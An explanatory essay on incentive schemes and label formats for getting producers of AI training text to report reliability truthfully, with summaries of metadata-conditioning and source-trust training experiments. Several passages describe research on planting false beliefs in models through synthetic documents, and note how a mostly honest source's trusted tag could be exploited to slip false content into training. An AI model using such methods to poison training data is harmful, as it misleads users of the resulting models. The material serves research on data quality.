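# Getting content producers to label the reliability of AI training data truthfully

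## What a reliability label is and why a producer might misstate it

A reliability label is a producer's own statement of how likely its text, or a claim in it, is to be correct. A producer is anyone who writes, publishes or sells text that may end up in an AI model's training data, such as a newspaper, a database company or a blogger. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and decides how to use the labels. Language models learn from so much text that no developer can check more than a small fraction of what it buys or collects. Producers often know more about how reliable their text is, such as which reporter checked the original figures and which article was reworked from a press release. A developer with that knowledge could pay less for the weak text, give it less weight in training or leave it out, provided that training on labelled text works as intended. But a producer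 who gains from a good label has a reason to claim one even for unreliable text.

Take a health-news site that sells 1,000 articles to a developer. The site marks each article "high" or "low", where "high" means that it considers the medical claims very likely correct. The developer pays $30 for an article marked high and $10 for one marked low, so the label premium, written *g*, is $20. To make a weak article deserve the high label, the site must pay an editor about $12 to compare it with the medical evidence and fix it. That $12 is the cost of reliability, *c*. There is also a checker, whom the developer can hire to examine articles after the sale. (The figures are invented.)

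Suppose 600 of the articles deserve the high label and 400 do not. If the site labels them truthfully, it earns 600 × $30 + 400 × $10 = $22,000. If it first spends $4,800 repairing the 400 weak articles, it can truthfully label everything high and keep $25,200. If it repairs nothing, labels everything high anyway and nobody checks, it keeps $30,000, which is more than it would make from either honest option.

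### Ignorance, carelessness and lying

A producer can mislabel content without lying. A site may label an article reliable because it accurately reports a clinical trial, and the trial may later turn out to be wrong, which the site could not reasonably have known. Fining the site for such errors will not improve its knowledge and may well lead it to give everything a low reliability label. Labels that can express uncertainty help, as does feedback on how accurate the site's earlier labels were.

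This sort of ignorance may be common. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), a work on data law that draws on fieldwork among data traders, reports that sellers often do not know what a dataset is worth to a particular buyer. Buyers therefore base the price on the seller instead of the data, for instance on a hospital's rank. But that finding is about usefulness, which depends on the buyer's project. A health site may not know how much its articles would improve a model and still know which ones an editor checked.

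The site may also mislabel articles through carelessness. It could check each article for $12, but instead it marks the 400 weak ones high because it generally trusts its writers. To make checking worth the money, the premium has to exceed the cost of checking, *c*, and the site must not be able to collect the premium without checking.

An editor may also have read the trial and know that the article exaggerates the drug's benefit, but still label its reliability as high. Neither feedback nor a more expressive label will help with that. To deter it, the site has to face a real chance of exposure and a loss big enough to outweigh the $20.

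Economic models of data markets make similar distinctions. In *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025), a contributor can save money by collecting fewer data points than the broker asked for, or can invent points to look compliant. A contributor can easily do both, since invented data hides the missing work. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) instead treats each seller's quality as fixed, so the buyer's task is to find the good sellers rather than to make sellers try harder. In the case of the health site, a developer that only wants to pick out careful producers needs truthful labels. If it also wants careless producers to improve, it must pay a premium above *c* as well.

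Whatever the reason for a false label, the checker sees only an article marked high that turns out to be wrong. A developer will drive away honest sites if it treats every such case as fraud, but forgiving every case lets liars pass off deliberate mislabeling as an honest mistake.

### What happens when labels are free and nobody checks

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that take no money or effort to make and that nobody can verify. If nobody checks the site's labels, they are cheap talk. The site will label both good and bad articles as highly reliable, and a developer that understands this will ignore the labels. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) makes the same point about datasheets, the documents in which sellers describe a dataset's origin and contents. If every seller can write a datasheet just as easily,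 having one is not a signal of quality.

Cheap talk can be useful. If the health site planned to use the finished model to answer its own readers' questions, it would want the developer to have accurate labels, and cheap talk would be enough. The conflict arises because the developer pays a premium for a high label, which gives the site a reason to be reliable but also a reason to claim reliability falsely.

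A market can shrink when buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, as George Akerlof described in 1970 using the example of used cars. Suppose the developer values a reliable article at $30 and an unreliable one at $10, and knows that 60% of the articles on offer are reliable but not which ones. It will pay at most the average value, 0.6 × $30 + 0.4 × $10 = $22. A careful producer that needs $25 to cover its costs drops out. The remaining mix is worse, so the price falls until only unreliable articles are for sale, even though the careful producer and the developer would both have gained from a trade at $27.

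*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, applies the lemons idea to training data and gives the textbook remedy, which is for sellers to provide information that buyers can audit. *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (2026) models one version of this, in which sellers hand over a few data points so that buyers can judge quality before paying. With articles, this works only if the developer draws the sample, because a site will choose its best articles.

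Unlike a car seller, a site that licenses an article still has it afterward, so the site may accept almost any price for work it has already done. The careful producer's archive therefore stays on the market, but the producer stops checking new articles, because no one will spend $12 on an editor for an article that sells at the same price without one.

### Rules that make the truth pay

Rules are incentive-compatible when telling the truth is each participant's best choice, given stated assumptions about the others. With only one site, we need only compare what the site is paid for a truthful label with what it is paid for a false one. The right-hand column below assumes that a checker examines every article and never errs, and that the developer pays nothing for a false high label.

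| What the article deserves | What the site says | Pay with no checks | Pay with perfect checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | $30 | $30 |
| High | Low | $10 | $10 |
| Low | High | $30 | $0 |
| Low | Low | $10 | $10 |

Without checks, a producer does better by answering "high" for both kinds of article. Perfect checks make the truthful answer better for the producer in both cases, so rules with perfect checks are incentive-compatible.

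Once one producer's pay depends on what another says, the assumptions start to matter. Suppose there is no checker, but a rival site has covered the same drug trial, and both editors know that the story is unreliable. The developer pays each site $20 if their labels match and nothing if they differ. The health site then earns:

| The site says | Rival says "low" (true) | Rival says "high" (false) |
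|---|---|---|
| "Low" (true) | $20 | $0 |
| "High" (false) | $0 | $20 |

The site does best by being truthful if its rival is truthful, and by lying if its rival lies. There is therefore a truthful equilibrium, in which nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else is truthful, but two lying sites earn as much as two honest ones.

Now bring back the perfect checker, who compares each label with the trial. The rival's answer no longer affects the site's pay:

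| The site says | Rival says "low" (true) | Rival says "high" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" (true) | $10 | $10 |
| "High" (false) | $0 | $0 |

Telling the truth is now a dominant strategy, meaning that it is a producer's best choice whatever the others do. This guarantee is much stronger because the developer doesn't have to hope that producers expect honesty from one another. A paper that describes its rules as "truthful" or "incentive-compatible" may mean either guarantee, so it is worth checking which. *Mechanism Design for Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020), for example, uses the weaker one, in which truthful reporting is a participant's best response when the others report truthfully.

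The stronger guarantee is sometimes impossible. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy study a broker who buys measurements of an unknown average from several contributors and has no other source of data. They prove that if every contributor has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do, that strategy is to collect nothing. When the others collect no data, a contributor can make up numbers for free, and the broker has no real data to check them against.

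Their model has a truthful equilibrium that needs only two contributors. The broker asks the contributor with the lowest cost per data point for all the data points but one, asks the contributor with the second-lowest cost for that one, and cuts both payments as the gap between their averages grows. Compared with having honest contributors, the loss is only the difference between the two contributors' costs per data point, and the authors prove that no truthful equilibrium can do better.

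This result applies only partly to articles. The comparison works because both contributors independently measure the same number. Two health sites often write about different things, and when they cover the same trial, they may both have copied the same mistaken press release. However, a developer with a checker has an outside source, which the broker lacked, so the proof that dominant strategies fail does not apply to the developer.

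### If faking is free, everyone must earn the same

An observation by Chen, Liu and colleagues sets a limit on any labelling scheme. They study companies that pool data to train models, and note that if a company could pass its data off as better than it is, any truthful mechanism would have to leave all the companies equally well off.

Let P(high) be what the site finally receives for an article it truthfully labels high, and P(low) what it finally receives for an article it truthfully labels low.

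1. The owner of a weak article can mark it high. If faking is free and nobody can detect it, the owner then receives P(high). Truth is the best choice only if P(low) is at least P(high).
2. The owner of a good article can always mark it low and receive P(low). Truth is the best choice only if P(high) is at least P(low).
3. Both conditions hold only if P(high) = P(low).

So the premium *g* has to be zero. The site then gains nothing by lying and will label honestly, but it also has no reason to spend $12 on an editor. A developer in this position can't both reward reliability and get truthful labels. Chen, Liu and colleagues conclude that there is no point in discussing the problem under those conditions. They go on to assume that the platform can recognise the quality of any dataset, so that a company can only understate its own. Their positive results depend on that assumption, which a developer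 buying health articles can't simply make.

Producers have a reason to label truthfully when a false high label earns them less, on average, than a true one. This can be achieved through checks with penalties, a bond that the producer forfeits if its label proves false, or a certifier who declines to vouch for bad work. Even a weak check may be enough to make sellers nearly truthful. In the scheme of Hu and colleagues, each seller states a price and a quality, and the buyer picks the seller offering the most information per dollar. The buyer then runs a lenient statistical test on the delivered data and voids the contract if the data fail. Sellers can have strong incentives to exaggerate without the test, but with it, a slightly cautious quality claim and a small markup on the price come close to being the seller's best option. The remaining distortion vanishes as the purchase grows.

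I would not expect checks on articles to come so cheap.

In Hu and colleagues' paper, the buyer can judge quality from the data because sloppy measurements are visibly scattered. But a false sentence about a drug dose looks just like a true one, so the checker has to find outside evidence.

### What producers and developers do today

Some writers already label the reliability of their work without being paid to. Appleton's *Epistemic Disclosure* describes how they open a post with an "epistemic status", a sentence or two on how they came to know the subject and how sure they are. The blogger Scott Alexander uses statuses ranging from "total conjecture" to "pretty good", and the blogger Gwern gives each post a certainty rating such as "highly likely". *Epistemic status*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that authors also disclose possible biases, such as funding from an organisation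 they discuss, and quotes a note giving the research time as about 40 hours. These are true reliability labels, or close to it. But nobody pays these authors more for a higher rating, so their honesty is poor evidence of what a health site would do with $20 an article at stake.

Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies Wikipedia's content to commercial users, includes "credibility signals" with every article. A customer can see whether administrators have restricted editing of the page, how many edits the latest contributor has made, and a model's estimate of the chance that other editors will undo the latest revision. In one example, a change to the page on the 2024 Summer Olympics had an estimated 72% chance of being undone. The signals come from community decisions, edit histories and models, so an author cannot raise them simply by claiming to be right. They don't measure correctness exactly,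 because Wikipedia's editors judge contributions by "verifiability, not truth".

Any payment for reliability would probably be set in a content licence. The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) gives publishers a machine-readable way to state their terms to AI companies. A publisher can ask for payment per crawl, per training use or per contribution to an AI answer, for example. It can also warrant that it owns the content, has authority to license it, knows of no infringement, has obtained privacy consents and has included no malware. The standard's list of warranties does not include accuracy, and a publisher can declare the content "as is". Someone could add a reliability label as an extension, but software that doesn't recognise the extension must ignore it. Publishers are also reluctant to vouch for content outside AI licensing.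 Under a model library licence from Liblicense, for example, the licensor disclaims all liability for the content.

The newer payment schemes reward use, or the buyer's own judgement of value:

- Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026) announces a marketplace that pays publishers on "delivered value". Microsoft gives the example of a user asking whether two medications interact, where a good answer depends on trustworthy content, but offers no payment for a publisher's statement that its content is trustworthy. A Microsoft executive told the trade publication Digiday that the company was still working out the pricing.
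- Google is testing payments to sites whose content contributes "significantly" to AI answers. Google decides what counts, and publishers see a monthly sum without the calculation behind it, according to Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*.
- Yahoo has joined a collective licence under which payments depend on how much content an AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher, as Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, reports.

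None of these schemes pays a producer for stating how reliable its own text is, and no public deal from 2025 or 2026 is known to do so. The closest example is in Google's *Partnerships to improve our AI products*, which lists "enhanced metadata and signals" among what content partners deliver. Google does not say whether those signals include a publisher's own estimate of its accuracy. In *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, Erickson describes payments for content rights, delivery, non-public material and contributions to AI answers, but does not mention such estimates. Private contracts may contain unpublished terms.

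The market is also moving away from the kind of sale in the example. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports a count by Rob Kelly, who tracks these agreements. The vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. Training is now the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 percent, and money is shifting towards content that models look up while answering. The size of the shift is uncertain because the first figure counts deals that included training, while the second counts deals that emphasise it. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) adds that the large deals seem to be slowing and that it is still unclear how to measure the value of content.

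Much of the web's text reaches AI developers without a sale. Digiday reports that Google's head of copyright policy told the UK parliament the company does not believe it needs a licence to train on content outside paywalls. A developer that takes text without paying can't add a premium to the price for honest labels. It would have to pay for the labels separately or reward honest labelling in some other way.

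## Choosing what the label says and testing whether training uses it

The health site in the example marks whole articles "high" or "low". It could instead give itself a single rating, rate every claim, state a probability or describe what its editor did. These labels differ greatly in how easy they are to prove false and how easy they are to inflate. The developer also needs to know whether training uses the label. If the trained model is the same with or without it, the developer has no reason to pay $20 for it.

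### A label for a site, an article or a claim

A single label for the whole site takes almost no effort to write, but it treats all 1,000 articles alike, even though the publisher knows that 400 of them are weak. A checker also has to sample many articles, because one bad article doesn't prove the label false.

Labels for whole sources are also easy for impostors to obtain. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed screenshots of news articles to models that read images as well as text, and asked whether the source was credible. They used eight outlets and six neutral articles, and changed only the name at the top of the page. In the model they studied most closely, the probability of "yes" rather than "no" was about 99.8% for the New York Times and 1% for the National Enquirer. The model's ranking of the outlets mostly agreed with professional ratings, so relying on the name is reasonable.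 But when the name conflicted with the evidence in the article, the name had about 1.8 times as much influence. A named author or a serious page layout did not override the evidence. The experiment tested how models judge a page they are shown, not how they learn in training. Still, a developer that assigns labels by the name on the page would give a trusted site's label to anyone who copies the name. It is safer to tie the label to files that the site itself delivers.

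Labeling each article separates reliable articles from weak ones, but it requires a definition of a reliable article. Suppose an article makes 40 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being right. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. The site could fairly call this article reliable, but a checker could object that it probably contains an error. To avoid this dispute, the label could state that at least 95% of the medical claims are correct, or that no error would change a reader's treatment.

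Labels for single claims avoid most of this trouble. If the site labels the sentence "the drug cut deaths by 12% in the trial", the checker can look up the trial. W3C's *Credibility Signals*, an open draft from the body that sets web standards, recommends describing the smallest unit that makes sense, which is usually the claim. The draft is mainly about signals recorded by observers, but producers' labels benefit from the same precision. But 1,000 articles with 40 claims each need 40,000 labels. If only some claims are labeled and the site chooses them, it will pick the safe ones, so the developer should choose them instead.

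### A category, a probability or a ranking

Categories such as "high" and "low" are quick to apply, but each needs to be defined by a number. One of W3C's questions about any signal is whether independent observers give it about the same value. Two editors could easily disagree about what "very likely correct" means, but they are less likely to disagree about "at least 95%". With only two categories, an article that is 60% likely to be right must still be labeled "high" or "low". The pay jumps by $20 at the boundary, so the site is most tempted to overrate borderline articles.

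A probability lets the site express its doubt, but a single error can't prove it false. If the site labels 100 claims "95%", about five should be wrong. If errors are independent, an honest and well-informed site would have ten or more wrong about 3% of the time, and 15 or more wrong less than 0.1% of the time. The checker therefore needs many claims before it can accuse anyone. A site can also cheat without failing this test by labeling 90 obvious claims and ten that are as likely to be wrong as right "95%" each, because on average 95 of the 100 will be right. The scoring formulas in the next section can give the site its best expected score when it reports its honest probability for each claim.

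In a ranking, the site orders its articles from most to least reliable. It can't mark everything high, because moving one article up moves another down. But a ranking doesn't show how reliable the articles are overall, and even a terrible site's best article comes first. The developer could ask each site for a ranking and have a checker estimate the site's overall error rate.

### A statement about truth or about checking

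The developer ultimately wants to know whether a claim is true. But if the label says the claim is true, an honest site can be blamed when a respectable trial it relied on is later overturned. The site could instead state what it did, for example "an editor compared every dose in this article with the published trial". The site always knows whether that statement is true, and missing records can show that it is false.

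The weakness is that an editor can check badly, by opening the trial and only glancing at the summary. W3C's draft has a useful test called "gameability". Designers should ask whether a signal burdens attackers more than everyone else, and whether using it would penalise people who have done nothing wrong. A bare "we checked this" fails because a liar can write it just as easily as an honest editor. Quoting the passage that supports each claim works better, because an editor who has done the work already has the passage, while someone defending a false claim has to invent one or misread a real one. The checker can compare the quote with the source in a minute. Requiring quotes would still penalise a small clinic's blog whose author knows the subject but keeps no records.

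| Label | What shows it is false | An easy way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| "Our site is reliable" | A high error rate across many articles | Mix weak articles with careful ones |
| "This article is reliable" | More errors than the stated limit | Mark borderline articles high |
| "This claim is 95% likely to be right" | Too many errors among claims with that label | Add obvious claims |
| "This article is more reliable than that one" | More errors in the higher-ranked articles | Add junk to fill the bottom places |
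| "An editor checked every dose against the trial" | Missing or contradictory records | Check carelessly |

For the health site, the most promising label probably combines a statement of the checking done on each article, including supporting passages, with probabilities for a few important claims chosen by the developer. The site can be held accountable for the statement even if medical opinion later changes, and the probabilities show the developer how confident the site really is in those claims.

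### Dropping text, weighting it or leaving the label in

The simplest way to use a label is to drop the text marked as low reliability. The developer trains on 600 articles and discards 400. This works with any training method, and the model can't learn errors from the discarded articles. But the developer also loses the many correct sentences in those articles, and reduces a careful probability to a yes or no.

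Weighting is gentler. During training, a model changes so as to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). The developer can multiply the loss on each article by a weight:

total loss = *w*₁ × loss on article 1 + *w*₂ × loss on article 2 + …

If articles labeled high get a weight of 1 and those labeled low get 0.25, a low article has a quarter of the influence on the model that a high one has. A weight of 0 is the same as dropping the article. Weighting suits labels that state a probability, since the weight can rise smoothly with the stated chance of being right. However, a low weight may only slow the model's learning of a false claim, especially if no other text contradicts it.

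There is little direct evidence on weighting text by its truthfulness in training. *ConflictScore* (2026), a paper on how language models handle contradictory evidence, reports a related experiment in which a model judged how trustworthy some retrieved documents were before rewriting its answers. The score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. The experiment used the model's own judgements at answering time, not producers' labels in training.

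The developer can also keep all the text and put the label in front of it, for example "Reliability: high" before a good article. The model then learns to predict each token from the label and the text so far:

loss = −Σ log *p*(token *t* | label, earlier tokens)

The training loss is usually summed over only the article's own tokens, so the model isn't trained to predict the label. This approach discards no text. The developer can later put "Reliability: high" in front of a user's question to try to get an answer that resembles the reliable text. This works only if the model has learned what the label means, which isn't guaranteed. Most of the relevant experiments test this third use.

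### Addresses and quality scores in pretraining

The largest experiments add labels during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each web page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 160 billion tokens, removing the domain names for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. It averaged 56.7 on ten tests, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training, which needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score.

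Gao and colleagues also tried using a classifier to keep only the best 70% of a larger pool of text, and the resulting model averaged 56.0. The comparison isn't fair, because the same classifier had already filtered the pool, leaving less bad text to remove. They also ran each experiment only once, and their classifier selected for general quality rather than truth. The result is still a reason to try training with labels before discarding text.

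It is less clear what the model learned from the addresses. When the researchers replaced each domain name with a random string, the same one for every page from that domain, the average was still 56.7. So grouping pages by domain was enough to help the model, even without respected names. A reliability label also groups pages, and could help for that reason alone.

But the model did learn to associate addresses with kinds of text. On a common-sense test with no worked examples in the prompt, it scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% with a trivia site's address before the question, and 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan. Even invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com helped, so a developer might well get better answers by prompting with "Reliability: high".

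Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several kinds of label. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, with a label in front of 90% of the text and an empty tag in front of the rest. Some models saw the full web address. Others saw a quality score, which a classifier had assigned according to how educational the page seemed. With addresses, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Quality scores brought no noticeable gain:

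| Label in front of the text | Average, no examples in the prompt | Average, five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Empty tag | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Web address and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 |

Addresses helped only when the prompt contained five worked examples. Adding the quality score eliminated this benefit, possibly because the two labels grouped the pages differently. Fan and colleagues also tried the recipe of removing addresses for the last 10% of training, but it didn't help, perhaps because they used different data and tests.

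The poor result for quality scores depended on how coarse they were. The dataset contained only pages that scored 3, 4 or 5, so the label had just three values. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, repeated the experiment with the classifier's unrounded scores, written as two-digit numbers from about 25 to 50. These finer scores also matched the 100-billion-token result after 60 billion tokens. Their final average was 47.3, against 46.6 for coarse scores, 47.7 for addresses and 46.7 for ordinary training. Where a label beat ordinary training, the researchers averaged three runs, which makes the small differences more credible.

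This is a reason to prefer probabilities to "high" and "low" if the developer plans to leave labels in the text. But combining addresses with fine-grained scores helped only early in training, and the final model was no better than one trained without labels. Developers usually have the address for free, so a paid label has to add something to it, which the score didn't do in this experiment.

*Beyond URLs* also describes a model trained with the same five meaningless tokens in front of most of the text. It averaged 47.1, so some of the gain from a label may come from the extra tokens alone.

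None of these labels states how likely a page is to be correct. A page can be highly educational and wrong, and most of the tests measure general knowledge, common sense and language skills. *MAPLE* (2026) is a little closer to the health site's business because it deals with news. It reports a modest but consistent benefit from keeping information about where articles came from, and the address probably provides most of the useful information. But its tests use questions whose right answer depends on the place, such as who is president, and don't cover false reporting.

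### When labels make a model worse

Labels can also do harm, because the model may come to depend on them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) studied this with artificial languages, which allowed full control over what the label revealed. A program built each sentence in five steps, using one of two sets of grammar rules at each step, so there were 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The label named the rule sets for none, one, three or all five steps. In training, half the sentences had the label and half had blanks in its place.

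The researchers then gave the models the beginning of a sentence, without a label, and counted how often they completed it grammatically:

| Steps named by the label in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| One | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Three | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| All five | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

When prompts were only five tokens long, training with full labels reduced accuracy from 81% to zero. With 25 tokens, the models recovered. Higuchi and colleagues traced the failure to the models' internal states. Models trained with detailed labels were worse at identifying the grammar from a short prompt. Yet average loss on unlabelled text was about the same for all the models, so a developer who monitored only loss would miss the damage.

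A reliability label might do similar harm. If careless articles are always labelled in training, the model may not learn to recognise careless writing itself, and most users ask short questions without labels. Natural language gives a model many more clues than these grammars do, so I don't expect a collapse to zero. But the result is a good reason to test the finished model with short, unlabelled prompts.

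### Whether models learn which source to trust

The pretraining results provide little evidence about truth. Two smaller experiments directly test whether a model learns more from a source that has been right before.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) used Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and facts about 4,000 famous people, whose names they replaced with made-up aliases. A "definition" then stated whom an alias stood for, for instance that "xyz" was Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings that gave no advance indication of which to trust.

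1. In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and on questions with answers. For one tag, the answers always fitted the definition: if the definition made "xyz" Cleopatra, the answers described a queen. For the other tag, they never did.
2. In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, with both tags. All of these were true, and there were no questions to show it.
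3. The researchers then asked about the new aliases.

The model answered better when the definition came with the tag that had proved reliable. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It grew as the link between tag and truth became stronger, and disappeared when each tag was right half the time. It was also larger in bigger models, and became noticeable only at one billion parameters. The researchers call the effect implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training changed how the model learned from later text without anyone programming it to.

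This is encouraging for a labelling scheme, because a label could acquire its meaning from its track record even if the word meant nothing to the model. But when asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a new tag than with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, though the model did better with the reliable tag when they merged the two training stages. They also stress that they used toy data.

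A trusted tag can also lead a model to learn false content. When the tags matched the truth for 95% of the people in the first stage, the model relied more on the tag than on the evidence. It learned false definitions with the trusted tag more readily than true ones with the distrusted tag. A producer that is honest 95% of the time could exploit this by passing off false content as reliable the other 5%.

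Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, gave GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, two competing news sources. "TechNews" and "BusinessNews" described 60 fictitious chatbots, and disagreed about what each one did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained descriptions without a source, which agreed with one of the two. The reliability of TechNews was the share of these that agreed with it. The researchers then asked what the other 20 chatbots did, and counted how often the model gave TechNews's version:

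| Reliability of TechNews | Reliability of BusinessNews | Answers matching TechNews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

The model strongly favoured the better source even when that source was wrong a quarter of the time. At 50% there was no better source to favour, so the 60% is roughly what guessing would produce. The test was easy in that the model only had to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues asked it to act on what the better source had said, their early results were inconclusive.

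In both experiments, other training text showed which source was right. The same would be true for the health site only where other articles cover the same claims. If its article is the only one about an obscure drug, nothing else in the training data shows whether the "high" label is accurate, so the model can only apply what it has learned about the label elsewhere.

### When a model ignores the warning

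An experiment in *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives much less reason for optimism. The researchers trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, on false documents. For each false fact, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true and mixed in as many ordinary web pages. They counted the model as believing the fact if its answers, for example to open questions, agreed with it.

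Then they put a disclaimer at the top of every false document. One version stated that the text was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. Another also identified which parts were wrong. The disclaimers reduced belief in outrageous claims, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on belief in more plausible falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane.

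The model understood the disclaimers. When the researchers showed it a document and asked whether to trust it, it easily identified the document as false, but it didn't use that ability while learning. The documents' apparent authority also made little difference. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the people and institutions in them with famous or invented ones, or removed them entirely, the model believed the claims about equally.

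One intervention did work. The researchers turned the false material into conversations and added an instruction saying that the facts were false but the model should pretend they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer held the beliefs. But a developer can hardly do this with the health site's articles, because nobody has yet sorted their true claims from their false ones.

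Differences in set-up probably explain much of why these findings seem to contradict the tag experiments. Thousands of answers in the training data agreed with the statements under one tag and contradicted those under the other, while the disclaimers had no such evidence behind them, only their wording. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran a version without the first stage, using "is" and "is not" as tags. The model learned the "is" statements better as measured by questions about names, but not by questions about facts such as the country where a person lived. Understanding a warning seems to help a model less than seeing evidence in training that the warning is accurate.

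Repetition also matters, because a warning has to counteract 40,000 documents that all support the same false claim. In the runs without disclaimers, the model usually began to treat a claim as true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. If a press release's exaggeration appears on thousands of health sites, marking each copy "low" may not keep the model from learning it, so dropping the copies would be safer.

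It may be possible to teach a model to take a label seriously. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a similar attempt to make a model believe any new fact that appeared in a tag. The researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on documents about many false facts, putting each fact in a tag before the documents that assumed it. This came close to the results of training separately on each fact in some tests and fell short in others, but the rate of belief kept rising as the researchers added more facts. A developer could likewise start with many claims that a checker has already verified or refuted, each correctly labeled, before relying on labels for unchecked claims. Nobody has shown that this works for warnings about plausible errors.

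### A test to run before paying for labels

Since the evidence points both ways, a developer should measure what labels are worth before offering a premium for them. It can do so with a smaller model and a sample of articles whose labels a checker has verified. At this point the question is whether accurate labels help, so the developer shouldn't mix it up with whether producers are honest. The experiment needs at least three versions of the same training run:

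- **True labels:** each article carries the label that the checker gave it.
- **Shuffled labels:** the articles carry the same labels in random order, so that there are as many "highs" as before but they mean nothing.
- **No labels:** the text is identical, with no reliability labels in it.

The difference in results between true and shuffled labels measures the value of the information in the labels. The difference between shuffled and no labels measures the effect of having tags at all. The five meaningless tokens in *Beyond URLs* suggest that this effect may not be zero. If the developer already has web addresses, all three versions should include them, because it shouldn't pay for information the addresses already provide. The developer should also shuffle labels within each site. Otherwise, true labels might do better only because they show which articles come from the same site.

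The model shouldn't be too small, because the tag effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters. The developer should repeat each run a few times, since the gains in the pretraining experiments were around one point. General tests won't be enough, so the developer should ask the model about the specific claims that the weak articles get wrong and count how often it repeats the error. The prompts should include short and long ones, with and without "Reliability: high" in front. The developer should then use the same true labels to drop text and to weight it, and compare the results. If labels left in the text don't affect the model, they may still be worth buying as a filter.

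The gain puts a ceiling on the label premium, *g*. One site's 1,000 articles are too few to show up in a large training run, so suppose the developer tests 100,000 articles from a hundred similar sites, of which 60,000 deserve a high label. It finds that true labels let it reach the same accuracy on medical questions with training that costs $780,000 less. (These figures are also invented.) If auditing the labels costs $180,000, then $600,000 remains for premiums:

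maximum *g* = ($780,000 − $180,000) ÷ 60,000 = $10

At the original premium of $20, the developer would lose $600,000. At $10, a site would have no reason to spend $12 on repairing a weak article. A higher premium might still be worthwhile if the repairs themselves make the model better. To find out, the developer could pay editors to fix a sample of weak articles, then compare the results of training on each version.

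## Scoring stated reliability against checked claims

Suppose the health site labels each claim the developer selects with a probability, such as 70%, that the claim is right. A checker, who we assume for now never errs, then looks up a random sample of those claims and marks each one right or wrong. The developer needs a formula that calculates a payment from the labels and the checker's results.

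The most obvious payment formula rewards exaggeration. Under this formula, the developer pays the stated probability, in dollars, if the claim is right, and one minus that probability if it is wrong. A label of 70% then earns 70 cents or 30 cents. A site that believes a claim is 70% likely to be right expects 58 cents from labeling it 70% and 70 cents from labeling it 100%, so it will label every claim it considers more than 50% likely as 100%.

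### Two formulas that reward honesty

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which stating one's real probability gives the highest expected payment. Let *r* be the probability the site states, *p* the probability it believes, and *x* the result of the check, which is 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one. The two best-known proper rules are:

- **Quadratic score:** 1 − (*x* − *r*)². The squared error (*x* − *r*)² on its own is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. A lower Brier score is better.
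- **Logarithmic score:** ln *r* if the claim is right and ln(1 − *r*) if it is wrong.

The proof for the quadratic score takes one line. The site expects the claim to be right with probability *p*, so its expected squared error is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The label doesn't affect the last term, which comes from the site's own uncertainty. The other term is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise, so the honest label is best.

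For a site that believes 70%, the expected scores are:

| Stated probability | Obvious formula | Quadratic | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.78 | −0.63 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.79 | −0.61 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.78 | −0.64 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.75 | −0.76 |
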